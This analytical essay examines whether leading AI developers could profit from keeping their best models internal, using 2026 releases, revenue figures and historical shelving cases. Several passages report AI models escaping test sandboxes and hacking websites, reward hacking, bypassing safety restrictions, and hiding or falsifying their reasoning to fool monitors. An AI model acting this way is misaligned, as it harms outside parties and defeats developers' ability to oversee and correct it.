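How much better Model 2 was depends on the measure. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted that it was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general index of ability, or about a month of normal progress. The gap was much wider on CoBench, a test based on Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gives a model the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood on a past date, and asks it to find the cause of a problem that the company's engineers later solved. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace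 its research staff would score at least 85%.

Public models probably caught up with Model 2 on general ability within weeks of its disclosure. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and its *System Card* (2026) for the pair puts Mythos 5.1 at 161.98 on the general index and Mythos 5 at 159.46. Mythos 5.1 therefore leads Mythos 5 by 2.5 points, while Model 2 led it by 1.5. However, the 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169, so the one-point gap between Mythos 5.1 and Model 2 could easily be noise. Anthropic also recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models, which makes scores from August and September hard to compare.

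Model 2 may have stayed ahead for longer on Anthropic's internal research. On CoBench, Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, another public model. Anthropic had added problems to the test by then, so Model 2's 62.8% isn't directly comparable with these scores.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, more plausibly passed it. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Mowshowitz (2026) described Mythos 5.2 as the most powerful model in the world in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, though outsiders can't rank models that companies keep private.

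METR's findings date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. Anthropic therefore already had a version of Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after the last date its August risk report covered. If that version was better than Model 2, as seems likely, Model 2 was Anthropic's best model for only a few months. We can't tell from these dates when a competitor reached Model 2's level, because no outside organization has published a comparison between Model 2 and a rival's model.

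### OpenAI's short delay

In August OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability had reached "critical", the highest level in its safety rules. On 18 August it paused some of its work on models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the company's unreleased models as misaligned to various degrees, meaning they sometimes acted against their intended goals. Four days earlier, Anthropic had said that its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary.

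OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about three weeks after the slowdown became public and two days after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. That left little time for Anthropic to pull ahead, as some observers had worried it would. OpenAI may have had a working version for much longer, so it held the model back for at least three weeks.

The delay didn't settle every safety concern either. When Astra launched, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reported that it wrote out its reasoning less often than earlier models, which made it harder to monitor. OpenAI said this was not deliberate.

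An unreleased model can also cause trouble outside the company, because the developer still has to run it to test it. In July, OpenAI models under test, not including Astra, escaped their closed environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that it had run one test 141,006 times with an unintended internet connection. In three incidents, its models had hacked real websites. Earlier in the year, a version of Mythos Preview had escaped its test environment and posted details of how it did so on public websites.

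### When two developers reach the same result

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI twice announced similar discoveries at almost the same time. The first time was on 23 November, when both companies published AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a statement in theoretical computer science that researchers had been trying to prove since the late 1970s.

It concerns two numbers calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas are almost the same, except that the determinant subtracts some of the terms that the permanent adds. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant, even for a large grid. The proofs show that there is no fast way to calculate the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications required grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

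The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic published its proof first and OpenAI followed the same day. Both proofs came with computer-checkable versions. OpenAI might have had its proof for weeks and published it only because Anthropic had gone first, so the shared date doesn't show that the companies found their proofs at the same time. Still, neither company could have kept the result to itself for long.

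Both companies wanted to keep part of the second discovery secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and saw no immediate threat to the public.

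Like Lemley's list of simultaneous inventions, these two coincidences leave out results that only one company found, so we can't infer from them how often developers duplicate each other's work. Secrecy about the cryptographic weaknesses also prevents outsiders from judging how closely the two discoveries overlap or which company was first.

But the companies' plans suggest they don't expect to be the only ones for long. Both said they would finish switching their systems to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses don't affect, in the first half of 2027, sooner than they had intended.

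## Do the old reasons for shelving apply to AI developers?

Anthropic and OpenAI withheld methods for attacking widely used encryption because other people could misuse them. Kodak, by contrast, held inventions back to protect film, AT&T to keep people using the telephone, and Xerox because it couldn't see how to make money from a personal computer. Some of those motives also apply to AI developers, but the best documented one, fear of cannibalization, is weaker in AI than it was in photography.

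### Protecting an existing product

Each digital camera threatened Kodak's film sales, but a company that moves from one Claude model to the next keeps buying the same kind of service from the same supplier, which adds the new model to its price list. Developers charge most business customers for the text a model reads and writes, measured in tokens that are each about as long as a short word. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investors' page, describes these charges as Anthropic's largest source of revenue, ahead of fixed contracts and of subscriptions that cost $20 to $200 a month.

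A new model reduces sales of the old one, but the developer loses out only if the new model earns less from the same customer. This can happen when the new model does the same work for less money. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors Opus 5.5 had cut its customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer who spent $100,000 on Opus 5 could then get the same work done for $60,000, and would have to give the model two-thirds more work for Anthropic to earn as much as before.

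Anthropic released Opus 5.5 anyway. Lower prices may have attracted the extra work, and each task may also have cost Anthropic less to run. But unlike Kodak in 1975, Anthropic had a rival, OpenAI, that was selling a substitute, so it would have risked losing the whole $100,000 if it had held Opus 5.5 back.

Competition doesn't always remove the motive to shelve an invention. The disk-drive makers Igami studied delayed new products even though they had many competitors. The motive is strongest in a developer with an older business to protect, such as Google, whose parent company earned more than half of its 2022 revenue from search advertising. Advertisers typically pay when somebody clicks their link, and a person who gets a complete answer from a chatbot has less reason to click. Kodak had a similar problem with film. When Google's leaders explained why they had held back LaMDA, they cited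 wrong answers and the company's reputation, not advertising. Executives rarely admit to protecting an old product, so this proves little either way. Without internal papers like the ones Clark found at AT&T, the main evidence that Google was protecting its advertising is that it had an incentive to.

Anthropic and OpenAI started without an existing business to protect, but they are now building one. Stratechery's newsletter essay *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argues that the leading developers need to sell finished software to users, because models alone are too easy to replace. Software companies that buy access to Claude may then compete with Anthropic's products. The essay predicts that Anthropic will restrict that access and offer more of Claude's abilities through its own products. If it does, cannibalization would become a stronger motive for holding back a model, because the developer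 would be protecting its software as Kodak protected film. But the public would still get the model in some form.

### Finding a way to charge

AI developers charge by use, much as Xerox did for the 914 copier but not for the $100,000 Star. Anthropic's customers can pay by the token with no minimum commitment, which makes Claude even easier to try than the 914, which cost at least $95 a month.

PARC's researchers had to persuade executives to enter a new business, whereas Anthropic employees who want to sell a new model already have customers and a billing system. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier.

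Developers can even charge for a model they consider dangerous while limiting who can use its riskiest abilities. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June that Anthropic had given more than 200 companies and governments access to Mythos Preview, and that OpenAI was offering vetted security researchers a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards.

Charging by the token works less well when a single answer is very valuable. In November, as Mills reported, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. The proof came from an unreleased research version of Claude. At a fixed price per token, a developer would earn no more from such a proof than from routine paperwork that used as many tokens. Mathematicians don't pay much for proofs, but a drug company might pay a great deal for a new drug. If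 models start to produce many discoveries that valuable, a developer could earn more by keeping the model and selling the results. Xerox couldn't see how to charge for its computer at all, whereas an AI developer might withhold a model because charging by the token captures too little of its value.

### Fear of harm

AT&T's managers feared that answering machines would hurt AT&T itself. AI developers mostly talk about harm to other people.

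The employees who spoke to Mills in November gave two main reasons for doubting that anyone could safely release the strongest models. One is how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks by trial and error and receives a reward when it passes a test. A more capable model is better at cheating on the test, and it may bypass safety restrictions if that earns a higher score.

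The other reason is that models are becoming harder to monitor. Researchers used to check for rule-breaking by having a model write out its reasoning and then reading it. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version to satisfy the people checking it. One researcher expected that models smarter than humans would "in fact be able to trick us successfully."

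Staff disagree about what to do. Some think researchers can solve these problems, and others want the companies to stop training new models. A third proposal is to keep future frontier models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit through specialized products for business, science and mathematics. Employees at several companies also complained that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

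OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more time for security.

Anthropic has a point about internal use. Withholding a model works well against misuse because criminals can't get access to it, but it does much less to stop the model from deceiving its developer or escaping. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased at the time. Developers can lose control of a model whenever they run it, so the fear of losing control is a better argument for not building the model than for keeping it in-house.

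AT&T could also enforce its decision, because it controlled the telephone lines. An AI developer can't stop a rival from offering what it refuses to sell. Early in 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department disagreed over limits on using Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department cut back its use of Claude, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). That dispute was about terms of use, but a developer that withholds a whole model faces the same problem.

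This helps explain why the companies want everybody to slow down together. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from Anthropic's prospectus, the document it published for investors before selling shares to the public, that Anthropic doesn't intend to slow down alone either.

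### Are the warnings marketing?

Warning that a model is too powerful to release also advertises its power. Stratechery sympathizes with critics who call Anthropic's warnings scaremongering for marketing, because the company restricted Mythos Preview as too dangerous, then sold a version of Mythos to the public two months later. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* makes a similar complaint, that both companies warned about the technology, then released bigger models and filed to go public.

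Stratechery accepts that the cautious release of Mythos may have been justified and that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say, but objects that their safety decisions keep turning out to be good for business. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, for example, it began storing data from all use of the model for 30 days, even for business customers whose data it had promised not to keep. Anthropic said it needed the data to catch people getting around the safeguards and would not train on it. Stratechery doubts that the company will resist using such valuable data for long.

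Some evidence counts against the marketing theory. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* cites a report by The Information that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to talk less about disaster. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's prospectus mentioned the risk to humanity's survival only briefly and played down the danger. If the warnings were mainly a sales pitch, one would expect the document used to sell the shares to include more of them. They might still attract customers or researchers. What staff told Mills is harder to explain as marketing, since many were criticizing their own executives.

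Marketing also explains a short delay better than a permanent one. A company can create demand by announcing a dangerous model and selling it two months later, but it gains much less from advertising a model it never intends to sell, as with Model 2.

### Using the model instead of selling it

Unlike Kodak's unsold camera, an AI model kept in-house can do useful work. Anthropic's researchers use Model 2 to write software, produce training data and automate other engineering work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

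Anthropic reported in its *S-1*, the prospectus it filed in October, that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Each engineer contributed on average over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. But Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that Anthropic didn't define a contribution or say how much of the code went into use without human changes. The increase in code also doesn't mean that progress increased by the same amount.

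Measures of completed research are more informative. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the work of developing the company's models in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction, with a human supervising. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

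In November, OpenAI published figures on research tasks that its staff delegated to agents (*Research acceleration*, 2026). Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step jobs without constant supervision.

| OpenAI's estimate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks that take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

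Researchers were also delegating different tasks by October, so part of the improvement may come from choosing tasks that suit the agents better. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

OpenAI's researchers find the agents worth using. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at customer prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, though the actual cost to OpenAI is probably lower. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to frontier agents, but the choice was hypothetical. The Rundown AI also reports that staff complained about the agents' poor research judgment. They credited humans with the ideas the study sampled from GPT-6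 Astra's development, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce important ideas for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

METR, the non-profit evaluator, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated rate depends heavily on the method. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different ways of analysing the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models.

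Even a speed-up at the low end of these estimates would be valuable, but that alone doesn't justify withholding a model, because the developer can use it and sell it at the same time. Anthropic's staff also relied heavily on Mythos 5, which customers could buy. None of these figures separates work done with internal-only models from work done with models on sale, so they can't show how much a developer gains by withholding one.

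Withholding a model helps a developer only if selling it would reduce what the developer gets from using it. That could happen if customers used chips that the researchers needed, or if rivals used the model to speed up their own research. Selling can also improve later models, because a developer that sold nothing could learn only from its own staff's use. Stratechery argues that data from real use is the most powerful way to improve a model and a major reason developers sell subscriptions so cheaply. It quotes an outside estimate that a $200 plan gives a heavy user $8,000 worth of Claude.

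### Keeping a model's answers from rivals

To distil a model, a rival sends it a very large number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The answers are valuable because they contain worked solutions, which the rival would otherwise have to pay people to write or let its own model discover by trial and error. The rival needs the answers but not the original model's parameters. If only the developer's staff can question a model, outsiders can't distil it unless somebody leaks its answers.

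Withholding a model doesn't stop independent invention. A rival with enough chips and good researchers can train an equally strong model without seeing the first one's answers. A patent would at least let the leader sue such a rival, but secrecy does not. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI was already finalizing a comparable model, so it almost certainly had not built that model by distilling Mythos.

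The formula for the exclusivity period shows how much this matters. Suppose again that each independent rival needs 24 months on average to match a model, and that releasing the model would let somebody distil it in six months on average. Both numbers are assumptions, and the calculation ignores all other leaks.

| Independent rivals | Mean exclusivity if released | Mean exclusivity if withheld |
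|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 months | 24 months |
| 4 | 3 months | 6 months |

Withholding the model adds more than 19 months of exclusivity if the developer has one serious rival, but three months if it has four. Preventing distillation is therefore worth most to a developer that is already far ahead of nearly everyone. The calculation assumes that a distilled copy is as good as the original, so it overstates the benefit of withholding if copies are usually worse.

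Anthropic has tried to deny rivals help without taking its models off the market. When it launched Fable 5, it planned to make the model secretly less effective for anyone using it to build frontier language models, which it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It later changed the policy so that Fable 5 openly passed these requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic justified the original restriction on safety grounds, because it worried about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. But the restriction would also protect its lead, so we can't tell from the policy alone which motive mattered more.

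Anthropic also guards information about how it works. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because Anthropic removed it, telling METR that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Keeping a model internal would not have protected that information if METR had published it, and a developer can keep such information secret while selling the model.

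### Which motives carry over?

| Motive | Older example | Does it apply to AI developers? | Does it favour keeping a model internal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting an existing product | Kodak's film | Weakly, except where a developer has another business to protect, such as Google's search advertising | Sometimes, but selling the model through the developer's own products may be enough |
| No way to charge | Xerox's personal computer | Mostly not, because developers already charge by the token | Only if the model's results are worth far more than customers pay for access |
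| Fear of harm | AT&T's answering machine, though AT&T feared harm to itself | Yes, and the developers mainly cite harm to others | Yes for misuse, much less for loss of control |
| Value in private use | Google's Borg, but not Kodak's camera | Yes, much more strongly than in the Kodak, AT&T and Xerox cases | Only if selling the model would slow the developer's research or help rivals |
| Denying rivals material | Renaissance's trading methods | Yes, because rivals can distil a model that is on sale | Yes, but the benefit shrinks as the number of independent rivals grows |

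## Could an AI leader afford to keep its best model to itself?

A developer that withholds its best model gives up sales now in the hope of better products, faster research or a longer lead. In July 2026, Big Technology argued that this could soon be worthwhile.

The newsletter starts from the claim that the AI race now has perhaps five to seven developers near the top, rather than one or two, because Chinese companies give away open-weight models and Google, Meta and SpaceX can pursue AI without worrying much about profit. With so many sellers, the price of access to a model falls, and most of the profit goes to whoever builds the best products with the models and owns the computers to run them.

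The paper advises an AI lab to sell access to its best model when it is far ahead, compete on products when it is level with rivals, and perhaps keep the best model for its own products when it is narrowly ahead. It describes OpenAI and Anthropic as narrowly ahead.

Hoarding here means that the developer lets the public use the model only through its own apps, so other software companies can't build anything with it.

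### Does each step hold?

A developer that is far ahead can charge a lot because its customers have nowhere else to go. Selling also makes sense because a drug company, for example, already has the laboratories, trial data and sales force that an AI developer would need years to assemble. But hoarding the model is also safest when the lead is long, since no rival is about to release the same thing, and selling it would let others distil it. A developer that cared more about staying ahead than about this year's profit might ignore the newsletter's advice and keep the model to itself.

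When several models are equally good, customers can use one seller's offer to bargain with another. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has urged companies to put a layer of software between themselves and the models so that they can switch suppliers. Microsoft sells such software, Fortune added. Buyers of digital cameras gained similar bargaining power when more than 70 makers competed for their business.

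Anthropic's accounts don't show a price collapse yet. In the last quarter of 2025, the company took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026, it took in $2.08 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). *Anthropic’s IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports an operating profit of $974 million that quarter, after the cost of training new models. So far, selling access has become more profitable as the field has become more crowded, though fast-growing demand may be hiding the effect of competition.

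The recommendation to hoard the best model is the weakest step in the argument. If a developer's lead is narrow, a software company can buy the second-best model elsewhere and usually make a product that is only slightly worse. The exception is a task that only one model can do, as writing exploits briefly was for Claude Mythos Preview. A developer could build a strong product around such a task, even with a small lead in general ability.

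It would then have to win customers before rivals caught up, and keep them afterwards. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) offers some support for this. Its analysts give leads on test scores a half-life of six to 12 months but expect the cost of switching suppliers to last. Their example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which brings in $2.5 billion a year. It is part of the systems that customers use to test and approve their own software, so they can't replace it just by choosing another model.

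If customers are reluctant to switch products, a few months' head start could win them for years. But a rival's customers would be just as reluctant to leave. And if Anthropic's customers stay mainly because switching is a nuisance, Anthropic doesn't need to withhold its best model to keep them.

### Altman's objection

The newsletter acknowledges that hoarding would probably wreck sales of model access, a serious problem for companies that were preparing to sell shares. Sam Altman of OpenAI objected for a different reason, telling an interviewer that week that "concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing." He repeated the warning in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). In September, he promised "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026).

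After those statements, he would find it awkward to keep the models for OpenAI alone. But he said he wanted to put the technology in everyone's hands, and OpenAI could do that through ChatGPT while refusing to sell the same model to ChatGPT's competitors. His statements are stronger evidence against complete secrecy than against the kind of hoarding Big Technology describes.

### A monthly balance

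OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune. That is about $4.2 billion a month. Suppose OpenAI would lose a fifth of that revenue if it offered only its second-best model, because customers would leave or buy less. It would then lose $0.83 billion a month in revenue. If serving those customers would have cost half of that, the net loss from withholding the best model would be $0.42 billion a month.

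The benefit of withholding the model is only the extra value of being its sole user, because OpenAI's researchers could still use the model if customers were buying it too. If that extra value is $0.5 billion a month, withholding the model produces a net gain of about $80 million.

In general, withholding pays when

*V* > *R* × *s* × *m*

where *V* is the extra monthly value of keeping the model private, *R* is monthly revenue, *s* is the share of revenue that depends on selling the best model, and *m* is the margin on those sales. The table shows how large *V* has to be for a company of OpenAI's size.

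| Share of revenue at stake | 50% margin | 85% margin | 100% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.21 billion | $0.35 billion | $0.42 billion |
| 20% | $0.42 billion | $0.71 billion | $0.83 billion |
| 40% | $0.83 billion | $1.42 billion | $1.67 billion |

If a fifth of revenue is at stake, the assumed $0.5 billion is enough to justify withholding the model at a 50% margin but far too little at 85%. The result therefore depends heavily on the margin, which outsiders can only estimate.

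A 50% margin is close to what Anthropic had left in the second quarter after spending $5.6 billion of its $11.6 billion in revenue on computing. But that spending includes training, and a developer that withholds a finished model has already paid to train it, so it saves only the cost of running the model for customers. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives a much higher margin, which presumably excludes training and is probably closer to the right one for this decision.

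Even 85% may be too low. A developer that rents its computers on contracts it can't cancel has to pay for them even without customers, so in the short run it loses nearly all the revenue. It can use the idle computers for its own research, but the value of that use then counts as part of *V*, which has to cover a bigger loss.

The one-fifth share is also a guess. Anthropic's third quarter gives some idea of what happens when customers find a developer's models less attractive. Its revenue rose 45%, to $16.8 billion, after growing by almost 150% the quarter before. Mowshowitz thinks the practical quality of Anthropic's models slipped for a while relative to rivals', when people disliked several versions of Opus and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Model quality explains only part of the slowdown, though. He also mentions complaints about how Anthropic stored customers' data and possible seasonal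 swings in demand, and growth of 150% a quarter couldn't have lasted anyway.

Still, Anthropic's losses seem to have been mostly new business that it didn't win, since its total sales kept rising. The monthly balance counts only existing sales, so in a market growing this quickly, it probably understates the cost of withholding a model.

Nobody has published an estimate of *V*, and its largest part is probably faster research. We can judge it by what a longer lead would cost. Suppose that keeping the model private makes OpenAI's research 10% faster than using and selling it at the same time, while rivals continue at their old pace. OpenAI's lead then grows by a tenth of a month every month. At a cost of $0.42 billion a month, one extra month of lead costs $4.2 billion, about as much as the company's monthly revenue. If research were 50% faster, the extra month would cost $0.83 billion.

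### What changes when a rival releases an equal model

While no rival sells an equally good model, customers who want something better than OpenAI's second best can't buy it elsewhere, and some will wait. Once a rival releases one, they can switch to it and may move the rest of their business too. OpenAI also benefits less from using its best model privately, because rivals and their customers then have the same abilities.

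At a 50% margin, OpenAI gains $80 million a month by withholding its model. If the share of revenue at stake doubled to two-fifths and the extra value of private use fell from $0.5 billion to $0.1 billion, it would instead lose $730 million a month. In the simple model of exclusivity, if OpenAI has four independent rivals, a withheld model stays exclusive for six months on average, which would earn OpenAI about $0.5 billion in total. It would lose all of that if it took three weeks to respond once exclusivity ended.

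A developer that holds a finished model in reserve might respond faster, since it can release the model as soon as a rival forces it to. This makes withholding less risky than these figures suggest. But the developer would need safeguards and enough computers for a sudden rush of customers. The slowdown over Astra's hacking ability alone lasted about three weeks. By then the developer has also lost the chance to charge extra for being first, so the late release mainly stops more customers from leaving.

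Governments can also reduce the value of a release. After the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) in June that such orders have a "chilling effect" and that OpenAI might hesitate before shipping its next model. In the example above, a 19-day suspension like Anthropic's would cost OpenAI about $0.5 billion in sales. OpenAI still released that model, GPT-5.6, to the public on 9 July, after a limited preview that the government had requested, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

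### Who would pay?

Anthropic looks well placed to cover the sales it would lose by keeping its best model to itself. In October, Tully put its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion. Its operating costs, calculated as revenue minus operating profit, were about $10.6 billion in the second quarter, or $3.5 billion a month. At that rate, its reserves would last almost three years with no customers. In November, the company also sold about $81 billion of shares to the public, in what the Associated Press called the biggest offering ever.

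Anthropic's prospectus lists seven computing contracts worth $630 billion, and the company can't cancel about 70% of that, or roughly $441 billion. That is more than twice its cash and the proceeds of the whole share sale combined. Anthropic signed the contracts expecting sales to grow enormously. It could lose some revenue for a few months without much trouble, but it can't pay for that much computing without customers or a great deal of new investment.

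Anthropic's shareholders can't easily force it to release a model. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A company that the founders control has 50.1% of the ordinary votes. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of the board.

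Shareholders can still sell their shares. The Associated Press put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, or about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors who pay that much expect growth. If the multiple stayed the same, losing a tenth of its revenue would cut the company's value by about $175 billion, and employees who own shares would bear some of that loss. Investors might accept the loss if they believed private use would earn more later, but they would have to rely on the company's assurance that it would.

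They also had reason to expect releases. The draft prospectus stressed continually introducing new models to stay competitive, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to check whether stronger safeguards could slow those releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models.

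OpenAI is in a weaker position. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported. Giving up another $0.42 billion a month would increase that loss by only about an eighth. The bigger obstacle is that OpenAI relies on investors to cover its losses. Its revenue had hardly changed in the two months to the end of November, and raising money would be harder if it also stopped selling its best product.

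Google could cover a loss of $0.42 billion a month from its much larger advertising income. But it has less to spare than it used to. The Next Web reported in October that spending on data centres had left its parent company with negative free cash flow (more cash going out than coming in). Google's wealth may matter more to other developers than to Google itself, because if OpenAI or Anthropic withheld a model, Google could afford to sell an equal one cheaply and take their customers.

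#### Safe Superintelligence

The AI developer Safe Superintelligence has managed without customers so far. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024 with the single goal of building a safe AI that can do everything people can. Three months later it had 10 employees and had raised $1 billion. By April 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026).

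The chipmaker Nvidia bought a stake in Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in July 2026, after a rare look at its research. SSI told reporters that the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). *Nvidia's $5 Billion Bet on Ilya Sutskever* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia invested $5 billion and that SSI had gone two years without publishing a model or selling anything. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put SSI's total funding at $7 billion and reported that a first product might be close. No product seems to have appeared by early December.

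So investors will sometimes pay for years of research without sales. But $7 billion would cover only about two months of Anthropic's costs at its second-quarter rate. Safe Superintelligence also has no customers to disappoint and has never publicly shown that it has a leading model. Its backers may be waiting for its first product, in which case they would not necessarily fund a company that kept its best model to itself permanently.

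### Holding back only part of a model

A developer can reduce most of these costs by selling the full model to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Organizations spent two months lobbying for access, Axios reported, which suggests they would have paid well for it. A small group of customers is also easier to monitor for misuse or distillation. But even 200 large customers are a small fraction of Anthropic's customers, 11,900 of which spend more than $100,000 a year by Tully's count.

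A developer keeps many more sales by releasing a guarded version of its best model than by keeping the model to itself. It can sell most of the model's abilities to everyone and block the dangerous ones, so it loses customers only where the safeguards get in the way. That happens less when the safeguards can distinguish defenders from attackers. Early safeguards got in the way quite often. After complaints about the first Fable, Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions in the next version, and about 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. The same week, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

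This form of withholding deals with misuse, but it barely protects a developer's lead. Everybody can still use the model for ordinary research and programming, and rivals can try to distil those abilities.

Selling products built on a private model protects the lead better, because customers see only the product's results. A rival could still subscribe to a programming tool and train its own model on the code it produces. The developer also gives up sales of model access to software companies, and metered access is Anthropic's largest source of revenue. Lorica notes that its customers are already moving beyond model access to products, so that cost may fall with time.

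Keeping the best model in-house also carries a legal risk. Ramzanali and Wheeler want the law to stop model providers from throttling competing applications through unfair prices, speed or quality of service. A developer that reserved its best model for its own applications would give them close to the advantage the proposal is meant to prevent, even though it could argue that it treats all outside companies alike by selling the model to none of them. AT&T had a similar advantage when it decided which answering machines people could connect to its lines.

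A developer can also withhold each model for a limited time. It sells a model as good as anything its rivals sell, keeps a better one to itself, and releases that one when a rival catches up. By then it has a newer model, so its best private model is always better than its public one. Customers have little reason to leave, so only a small share of revenue is at risk. OpenAI and Anthropic already do something like this, if only because testing takes time.

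### How withholding could last

A developer could keep up these delays for years if using its best model privately made its research much faster than its rivals'. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making something similar the core of its business plan. Anthropic plans to "close the loop" by having AI improve the next AI, and the prospectus claims that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

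Suppose a developer starts three months ahead and works at one and a half times its rivals' pace for a year. It makes 18 months' worth of their progress in 12, so its lead grows to nine months. It could then keep its newest model for research, including work on the next model, and sell one several months old that still beats everything else on the market. Those sales would pay for the computers. If each new model were also better at research, the lead could grow faster still. At some point the developer might earn more from discoveries or new products than from selling access to its models.

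A leader could more easily keep its best model to itself if its rivals did the same. If the staff who want to keep future frontier models internal prevailed at both Anthropic and OpenAI, neither company would lose many customers to the other. A law that applied to every developer would work better than informal restraint because it would also bind Google and other companies that hadn't held back, at least in countries that enforced it. Without such a law, an explicit agreement between the companies might break antitrust rules.

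### Why it might not last

In that example, the developer moves one and a half times as fast as its rivals, but they use AI for research too. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported large increases in the work their agents complete. If private models make both companies twice as fast, neither gains on the other. A developer would need better models, more computers or better researchers than its rivals to pull ahead. Withholding a model frees some computers, but it doesn't directly provide better models or researchers.

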